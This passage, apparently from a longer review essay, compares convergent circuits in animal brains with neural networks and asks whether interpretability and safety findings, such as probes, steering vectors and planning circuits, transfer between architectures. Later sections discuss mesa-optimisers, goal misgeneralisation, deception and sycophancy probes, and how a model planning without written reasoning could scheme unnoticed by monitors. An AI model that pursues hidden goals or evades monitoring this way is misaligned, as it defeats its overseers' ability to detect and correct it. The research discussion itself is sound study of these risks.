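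Their sensory circuits have similar wiring. An input neuron receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and passes them to an integrator neuron. The integrator connects to an output neuron, which sends the result to other parts of the brain. Birds have two such circuits, one in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) and another in the hyperpallium.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tested whether these circuits share an origin. At three stages of development, they gave chick and gecko embryos a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, and later located the neurons that had formed at each stage. They compared the results with the known sequence of neuron formation in mice.

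| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | Which neurons form first |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal | Output neurons |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal | No clear order |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal | Output neurons |
| Chick DVR | Ventral | Input neurons |
| Gecko DVR | Ventral | Input neurons |

The team also compared the active genes in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that form early. Excitatory neurons, which carry signals along the three-step circuit, differed greatly between the species. When the researchers grouped similar cells from both species, four of the six excitatory groups came mostly from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, came mostly from one species. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals probably evolved their circuits separately, though partly from inherited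 cell types.

Two other papers that *Science* published in 2025 support this mixed picture. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024 preprint) compared the whole pallium of chickens, mice and lizards. Most inhibitory neurons matched across species, but outside the hippocampal region the excitatory neurons had diverged substantially. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compared the DNA sequences that switch genes on and also found that inhibitory neurons were highly similar. In all three studies, the one exception among the excitatory neurons was those in the bird's mesopallium, which resemble neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

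The case for convergence depends on what counts as homology. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that homologous circuits must develop from the same region in the same way, while other researchers call neurons homologous if they use the same genes, wherever they form. Zaremba and colleagues found that neurons in the hyperpallium and part of the DVR become more alike late in development, even though they come from different regions of the same embryo, so similar gene activity doesn't prove a shared origin. The gecko's dorsal circuit develops in the same region and apparently the same order as the mouse neocortex. By Rueda-Alaña and colleagues' own criterion, those two could be homologous rather than convergent, although the gecko data come from only two or three embryos per stage.

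These studies compare how sensory circuits develop, and the chicken is the only bird they include. They can't show whether a crow and an ape reach decisions in the same way.

### Do animals plan in the same way?

The most direct evidence of planning inside an animal's brain comes from place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular place. While a rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through its surroundings. Neuroscientists call this replay. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded place cells in rats that repeatedly returned to a remembered food site in an open arena. Just before a rat set off, the sequences tended to trace the route it was about to take. In 2022, John Widloski and Foster reported that replayed paths went around barriers, even after the researchers moved the barriers.

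Replay may often serve memory instead. In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that replay in a maze with many options mostly reflected places the rats had visited, and did not predict their next choice. In an earlier experiment, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and the rats became worse at learning a task that required remembering their previous trip. This shows that the bursts are useful, but not that the rats choose between replayed routes. An experiment equivalent to Bush and colleagues' edits in Sokoban would replace one replayed route with another and test whether the rat follows the new one.

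The evidence that food-storing birds plan comes mainly from behaviour. In 2007, Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues let scrub jays learn that they would get breakfast in one room but not in another. When the birds could store food in the evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast. They may have anticipated being hungry, or simply associated that room with hunger. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that such experiments rarely show which explanation is correct, because results that could be explained by an internal representation can usually be explained in other ways too. They describe similar disagreement over whether New Caledonian crows that select tools for later use represent their future needs.

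Hippocampal activity in food-storing birds resembles that in rats in some ways. Hannah Payne and colleagues found place cells in tufted titmice in 2021, and Selmaan Chettih and colleagues later found that each food store a chickadee makes has its own pattern of hippocampal activity, which returns when the bird retrieves the food. These findings concern place and memory rather than choosing between future routes. The similarities may also be inherited rather than convergent, because Zaremba and colleagues found that excitatory cell types in the hippocampus, unlike those in much of the pallium, are well conserved between birds and mammals. If birds were found to replay future routes as rats do, both might have inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor.

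Jumping spiders would be a better test because they have no hippocampus and their lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. In the 1990s, Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson showed that *Portia* spiders can study two walkways from a perch and then usually take the one that leads to prey. Later work suggested that simple scanning rules, such as following a walkway with the eyes until it reaches a gap, might be enough to explain this.

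Rats, jays and spiders may all plan in some sense, but nobody knows enough about the steps they use to say whether they share an algorithm. Barton and Barrett doubt that the question is well posed. They argue that researchers have taken concepts such as planning from human psychology and treated them as separate from the senses and bodies that guide each animal's actions. They expect animals with very different bodies to often have different mechanisms, even when observers describe their behaviour with the same word. A rat sniffing its way through a maze and a jay flying between its stores may have even less in common than the Sokoban and chess networks.

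### Why planning might pay on land

Planning takes time and requires information about distant places. In *The neuroecology of the water-to-land transition*, MacIver and Finlay propose that life on land provided both. They estimate that an eye 20 millimetres across could see a black disc 30 centimetres wide from at most 7.5 metres in coastal water, but from about 800 metres in air. If a predator approached at 10 metres per second, an animal that saw it at those distances would have less than a second to react in water and about 80 seconds on land.

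In simulated chases between predators and prey, planning was most useful in habitats like savannah, where patches of vegetation break up open ground. It was less useful on open plains, where prey can see far but have nowhere to hide, and in dense forest, which blocks the view. As in Sokoban, planning is especially useful when a mistake can't be undone, such as running into a predator's path.

The fossil record supports part of this account. Eye sockets roughly tripled in size as vertebrates moved onto land, which would have greatly improved vision in air but barely affected vision under water. But fossils don't show how an animal chose its route. Even if the hypothesis is right, planning may have evolved only once. Vertebrates moved onto land nearly 400 million years ago, well before the lineages of birds and mammals separated, so both could have inherited an early form of planning from a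 common ancestor that already lived on land.

### Comparing 630 models with brains

Artificial networks seem to offer a cleaner test of convergence, since they share no ancestor with any animal. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow, from four people looking at thousands of photographs. The vision models received the same photographs, and the language models received written captions for them.

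The team measured similarity with a nonlinear version of CKA. They divided each model's layers into eight groups by depth, compared the sixth group with 180 brain regions, and averaged the nine highest scores (the top 5%). Better models tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. A straight line would therefore explain about 79% of the variation for language models and 28% for vision models.

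The resemblance also developed early in training. Vision models reached about 85% of their maximum brain similarity after 20% of training, while their accuracy rose more gradually. In language models, similarity levelled off after about 10% of training, when scores on two language tests were still at most half their final level. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance.

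A 2026 conference abstract for the same study, *Alignment between Brains and AI*, more cautiously calls these representations an "early-emerging correlate of learning". It adds a statistical test in which past similarity predicted future performance more reliably than past performance predicted future similarity. But one quantity can predict another without causing it. For example, if a network first learns which shapes and textures tend to occur together, its similarity to the brain could rise immediately, and its accuracy only once other layers have learned to use that information.

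The scores also depend on how researchers measure similarity. When Shen and colleagues changed the width of the CKA kernel or compared nearest neighbours instead, the models' ranking stayed much the same. But all these measures compare the geometry of responses to the same images, so they could share a bias. The brain regions that matched best did change with the kernel width. As the kernel widened, relative similarity fell most in the first visual area and rose most in a region behind the forehead. A claim that models resemble a particular part of the brain therefore depends partly on the kernel width researchers choose.

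Shared data could explain some of the resemblance. *When neural network representations converge* (van Bree, 2024) discusses a study by Chen and Bonner, who found that the dimensions of activity that many networks share are also the ones most similar to human brain activity. These dimensions might only reflect which visual features tend to occur together in the training data. Van Bree finds it more exciting that they might reflect the demands of the task, and points out that brains don't learn from curated image collections. But the images used to train vision models show the same world that people see. Dimensions shared by untrained networks also predicted brain activity fairly well, so some of the resemblance comes from the networks' design rather than their training.

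The 630 models aren't independent cases either. Many of the language models belong to a few families, and some are retrained versions of others in the sample. Biologists who compare species have to correct for relatedness, because twenty finch species don't provide twenty independent tests of a hypothesis. The same correction would make the correlation among language models less certain than a sample of 36 suggests.

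When Shen and colleagues grouped the models by their full pattern of similarity across brain regions and layers, convolutional networks and transformers mostly formed separate clusters. Transformers also scored slightly higher than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Better performance thus made both kinds of model more brain-like by this measure, but differences between them remained. These results don't concern planning, because the people were only looking at pictures.

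### How far the analogy holds

A convolutional agent and a transformer resemble two separate lineages because they face the same task with different wiring and, if both start from random weights, neither can inherit a finished circuit from the other. A shared planning circuit would therefore not be homologous in the strict sense. Such convergence might resemble the animal cases, in which different cells and codes carry out a common strategy such as comparing arrival times.

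Neural networks have more in common with each other than separate animal lineages do. Nearly all of them learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. If gradient descent favours some solutions, two networks could learn the same one even though the task allows many others. The match would then be evidence about the training method as well as the task. Animal circuits come from natural selection, development and learning during life, so a match between a network and an animal is harder to attribute to a shared method.

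Networks can also learn the same solution from their training data. If Leela's convolutional networks and transformers represent the same future moves, this may be partly because both learned to copy searches guided by earlier networks. The similarity would then be closer to inheritance than to independent discovery.

Engineers also copy designs that worked elsewhere, which is how residual connections spread from vision networks to transformers and chess programs. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both used the DRC, so similarities between their Sokoban agents are weak evidence about other designs.

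Brains are also under pressure to use few neurons, because each one uses energy. Borst believes that the motion circuit of flies and mice needs the fewest cells possible, and the theorems on forced alignment apply best to such minimal solutions. Trained networks have spare capacity, so they may be under less pressure to converge than brains are.

On the other hand, researchers can train networks repeatedly, and they can change the architecture while keeping the game and the data fixed. Biologists can't rerun the history of life or control a lineage in this way, so the closest they can come is to compare related species that live in different conditions. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* gives the example of two species of deer mice. A midbrain circuit controls escape from threats in the species that lives among dense vegetation, but not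 in the one that lives on open dunes, where freezing may be safer. Anyone who had studied only the first species could have mistaken a local adaptation for a general rule. Neuroscientists have not agreed on how many species they need to study before calling a circuit general, and there is no agreed number for network architectures either.

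## Whether safety findings carry over between architectures

Whether a finding about one network carries over to another depends on the kind of finding. A safety team could reuse five things from the Sokoban studies, and some require much more similarity between the two networks than others.

| What might carry over | Example from Sokoban | What the new network has to share |
|---|---|---|
| A research method | Probe for a plan, watch it form, then edit it | Some readable form of the plan |
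| Concepts to look for | The direction in which a box will next leave a square | A similar way of dividing up the task |
| A probe or steering direction | The 32 numbers that stand for "push right" | Activations that match after a known conversion |
| A circuit | Kernels that extend a route by one square | Parts that do the same job |
| A general conclusion | Rewards alone can produce an internal planner | Only the conditions behind the conclusion |

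### Methods and concepts

Bush and colleagues intended their procedure for any model-free agent. They illustrate it with Breakout, a video game in which a bouncing ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Researchers would guess that the agent plans which bricks to remove over the next ten hits, probe its activations for those bricks, and check whether the plan develops into a tunnel through the wall. They would then edit the activations to make the agent tunnel somewhere else.

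The procedure has already worked on a ResNet, after the team quadrupled the magnitude of the vectors they added. Without this rescaling, they might have concluded that the ResNet has a plan but doesn't use it.

The ResNet and the DRC both keep a separate activation vector for every square, though, and the single-square probes rely on this. Bush and colleagues expect that assumption to fail for some agents, such as an MLP that controls a simulated robot. A probe would then have to read a whole layer, and a probe that large is more likely to compute the plan itself. The procedure also assumes that a linear probe can read the plan. If a probe finds nothing in a new architecture, the agent may not plan, or it may store its plan in a form the probe can't read.

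So far, the useful concepts have depended more on the game than on the architecture. The same two concepts worked in the ResNet and in three DRCs of different shapes, while a DRC that played Mini PacMan required a different one. But all these agents are convolutional. A transformer trained on Sokoban might first match boxes to targets and compute the pushes only near the output. A probe for push directions would then detect them too late to show how the plan formed.

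### Probes and steering directions

A direction from one network means nothing in another until researchers convert it, because even networks that differ only in their random seeds arrange their activations differently. The simplest conversion is a rotation. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs, centre the activations, and find the rotation *R* that minimises

Σ ‖*R* *a*(*i*) − *b*(*i*)‖²,

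where *a*(*i*) and *b*(*i*) are the two networks' activations for input *i*. A probe direction *w* from the first network becomes *Rw* in the second.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used 600 unlabelled sentences to fit such rotations between six language models from four families. Five are transformers, and the sixth mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet's recurrent layers. The table shows AUCs for their simplest probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

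| What the probe detects | Probe trained on the same model | Probe from another model | Labelled examples a new probe needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 0.98 | 0.97 | 4 or fewer |
| Difficulty of maths problems | 0.79 | 0.78 | 57 |
| Truth of a statement | 0.87 | 0.82 | 21 |
| Whether the model will change its answer to match the user's bias | 0.78 | 0.71 | – |

The first three rows are impressive, but the last column shows that the transfer saves little work. Anyone with a few dozen labelled examples can train an equally good probe from scratch, and Alpman and Altun recommend doing so when the original training texts are available.

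The last row is the most relevant to safety, because its labels depend on what the model does and not only on the prompt. If one model gives in to the user on a prompt and another doesn't, a perfect copy of the first model's probe will be wrong about the second on that prompt. Agreement between the models on these prompts was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Such disagreements explained between 31% and 98% of the drop, depending on which prompts the researchers counted.

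Labels for deception are hard to get, so being able to reuse a probe trained on another model would be especially valuable. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on one family of language models also detects deception in others, but that this result becomes less reliable when the researchers control for text length.

Safety findings transfer more easily from a model to its own successors than between architectures. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. Further training rotated the direction that distinguishes harmful requests by up to 35 degrees, but the original probes ranked requests about as well as before. Geometry helps explain this, since even at 35 degrees the old probe picks up 82% of a change along the new direction (cos 35° ≈ 0.82).

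However, a probe with a high AUC can still flag too many harmless requests. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but more harmless requests cross the threshold. In the study, a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Results have been more mixed when researchers use a direction from one model to change another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned linear conversions between smaller and larger models of the same family. Probes transferred well. Transferred vectors that make a Gemma model answer in another language worked about as well as the receiving model's own vectors for some languages, but hardly at all for others. Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse. *Shared Global and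 Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from two smaller Llama 3 models to a larger one, where most had similar effects. Its method requires the models to arrange their output vocabularies similarly.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, transferred steering directions between model families and even between types of data. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's activations that most increases the word's chance of appearing in the output. They fitted a rotation from one language model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The rotated directions kept 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear conversion. In another experiment, they subtracted a text-only model's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant" and rotated the result into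 a model that can also process images. When they added it to the second model's activations for a photo of a dog, the model answered that it saw an elephant.

The 92% figure compares two kinds of conversion, so it doesn't show how a vector taken from another model compares with the receiving model's own. The experiments also test directions that promote a particular word or image category, which is simpler than steering a plan or a motive. Alpman and Altun's preliminary attempts to write converted activations or weights back into a model failed.

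These studies mostly compare transformers with other transformers. A convolutional agent and a transformer that both play Sokoban could process the same levels, so researchers could fit a rotation between their activations square by square. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible conversions matched two models' activations better on ordinary sentences but transferred probes less well, because they distorted the directions the probes used. A conversion fitted on ordinary Sokoban levels might likewise match the agents' representations of walls very well but their representations of plans badly, so researchers would have to choose the levels carefully.

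### Circuits

Among the planning networks, the only circuits that researchers have found repeatedly are the path channels and extension kernels in five DRCs with different random seeds. The evidence from language models is mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that circuits for multi-step reasoning questions look similar in a small Gemma model and the much larger Claude. But GPT-2 and Pythia seem to differ in how they complete a sentence with the right name.

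A part can also keep its original function and gain a new one. Chen and colleagues found a feature in a small GPT-2 model that switches off an attention head. When they transferred it to a larger GPT-2 model, it switched off a head there too, but also switched another on.

Repairs depend on a network's circuits, so they may be hard to reuse in other architectures. Taufeeque and colleagues enabled the DRC to solve larger levels by strengthening the kernels that maintain its hidden state. A ResNet or an ordinary transformer doesn't pass a hidden state through the same kernels repeatedly, so it has no equivalent kernels to strengthen. The diagnosis that plans fade as routes get longer would still be worth testing in these networks.

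### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser?

A general conclusion can hold for two networks that share no parts. The most ambitious general conclusion in this literature is Taufeeque and colleagues' claim that their Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimiser.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" in 2019 for a learned system that itself optimises for a goal. Training optimises a network's weights to increase the reward. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, its goal may differ from the reward. A common analogy is natural selection, which favoured having many offspring but produced humans who use contraception. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that the learned goal is desirable.

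Nobody had a clear example of a mesa-optimiser in 2019. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that some transformers are mesa-optimisers because they learn to fit a line to the examples in their input. Taufeeque and colleagues object that fitting a line isn't the behaviour of an agent with a goal.

They argue that the DRC is a better example because it has both an internal planning process and something like an internal value, the activation in its path channels, which determines the route the agent chooses. This value differs from the training reward. In their version of Sokoban, each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a route six squares longer loses at least 0.6 more reward. The path channels don't reflect this penalty, which is how the team could get the agent to choose the longer of two partly drawn routes.

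The experiment is at least as clear evidence of a planner with an imperfect shortcut as of one with a different goal. In normal play, the agent still tends to minimise steps, because the shorter route usually connects first. It chose the longer route only from an artificial state in which the researchers had given that route a head start. Supporters of the different-goal reading could reply that inner alignment is about what happens in unusual states, but an imperfect shortcut could also explain the agent's choice in this one.

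The step penalty may also influence the part of the DRC that predicts future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this part probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network represents the length of its plan, even though the competition between routes does not depend on that length.

The claim also depends on what counts as optimisation. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk about this work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define it as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The DRC does this for the route of a single box, but nobody has shown that it compares complete solutions to a level. The slides describe the agent as having only "sort of a value function".

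The DRC is therefore good evidence that rewards alone can produce an internal planner, but much weaker evidence that such a planner will have its own goal. Even the first conclusion is only about what is possible, because one architecture that plays one game is not enough to estimate how often other networks learn to plan.

### Goals that training can't tell apart

A learned goal can differ from the intended one in more harmful ways. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues an unintended goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

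This finding should carry over between architectures better than most, because its main cause is in the training levels. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward can't favour either goal in any network. But the architecture may influence which goal the network learns. For example, architectures might differ in whether they detect a small coin or the wall at the end more easily.

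In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied the internals of one of these agents, a convolutional network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the situation. The researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. They could often draw the agent to another square by raising the activation there in one of these channels, but their control was only partial.

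Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route in Sokoban, while Mini and colleagues changed the destination. Researchers can learn more about an agent's goal by editing its destination. They could try this in the DRC by moving the activation that marks a target to an empty square and checking whether the agent pushes a box there.

The maze network also provides one of the clearest examples of a method that worked in more than one architecture. Mini and colleagues could make the agent ignore the cheese by recording its activations with and without the cheese and subtracting the difference. Later in 2023, some of the same researchers steered GPT-2 XL, a transformer, using differences between its activations on contrasting prompts. They reused the method for finding a vector, but none of the maze network's vectors or channels.

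### Planning in language models

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They gave it a line of verse that ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed this representation or replaced it with that of another word, the model often wrote a different line that led naturally to a different ending.

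Hanna and Ameisen use a two-part test for planning. In forward planning, the model's representation of a future word causes it to write that word later. In backward planning, the representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. The second requirement rules out many cases in which a probe can predict a later word. For instance, when a model has learned to write 0, 2, 4, 6, the later numbers are predictable, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

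Researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One task was to complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, but those with 4 and 8 billion weights had a rudimentary form of the same mechanism. When the researchers multiplied the activation of the features for the planned word by five, these two models chose "an" much more often.

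The result was weaker for rhymes. The Qwen models mostly wrote the second line without much planning, then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line near the end and found a word to match. When the researchers suppressed the original rhyme sound and strengthened another, the largest model ended its line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy in ordinary rhyming. But the words before the new rhyme did not make it easier to reach, so the model showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning.

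Other studies from 2026 disagree about how common this kind of planning is:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and reports that this altered both forward and backward planning in all of them.
- *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict the rhyme at the line break, and found that this worked increasingly well in larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models.
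- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) edited features at the line break in smaller open models and found no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines.

The papers disagree partly because their tests differ. *What's the plan?* defines backward planning as using the planned word to generate the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen also found that steering changed those words, but they then tested whether the new words made the rhyme easier to reach. *Planning or Improvisation?* suggests that the negative result may have occurred because the models are too small, because its tools missed the plan, or because the models choose the rhyme only when they get to it.

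Larger language models probably represent some rhymes in advance, since the studies cover several model families. But the models are all transformers, so the results are better evidence about the effect of size than of architecture. They also don't suggest a general planner. Hanna and Ameisen found that even a single model uses different circuits for choosing "an" and for rhyming, so researchers who understand one circuit can't assume they understand the other.

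Training may matter too. During pre-training, a language model predicts each word of an existing text and then sees the correct word, so if it fails to plan for "an", the text supplies "an" anyway. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. The Sokoban agents were trained with reinforcement learning from the start. Comparing one language model before and after reinforcement learning would test their suggestion without changing the architecture. Until then, weak planning in Qwen-3 is a poor guide to much larger models that have had a lot more reinforcement learning.

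### What a board game leaves out

A board gives a network an obvious place to store a plan, but in a text, the position of a planned word doesn't exist until the model has written everything before it. The model has to store the plan somewhere else, such as at the line break, and researchers may not know where to look or what to look for. The Qwen models represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the features for the planned noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

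A language model that reasons in text before it answers can also list steps, reread them and revise them, so much of its search may take place outside any single forward pass. Researchers can read this text more easily than activations, but it may leave out part of the plan. Hanna and Ameisen warn that a model able to plan without writing could scheme (pursue a secret goal) without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning. They found little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3, but larger models were better at planning.

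Language models also have more mixed objectives. Every successful plan in Sokoban ends with boxes on targets, so researchers know what representation of the goal to look for inside the network. A language model learns to predict text, then to give answers that people prefer, and often to solve problems with checkable answers. It may have no single feature corresponding to Sokoban's targets, and its goals may change with the context, as they did in the much simpler maze network. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broad action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and tracing its causes backward, but few researchers have tried this.

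### When another part of the network overrides the plan

Researchers who fully understood a planner in a language model might still be unable to predict what the model would do. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela finds a winning chess move and then plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues report that in 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, and the final stage of the network then replaced it. A monitor that read the plan at that point would have predicted the wrong move in all of those cases.

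A monitor for a language model could make the same mistake. It would raise a false alarm about the model's behaviour if the model represented a harmful plan but a learned tendency to refuse blocked it. It could also miss a harmful answer if the plan was harmless but a habit learned elsewhere in training produced that answer.

Testing only the answers, by contrast, can make a model that finds a harmful plan and suppresses it look as safe as one that can't find the plan. Further training or a different prompt might remove the suppression. In Leela, steering a single layer recovered most of the forgotten solutions.
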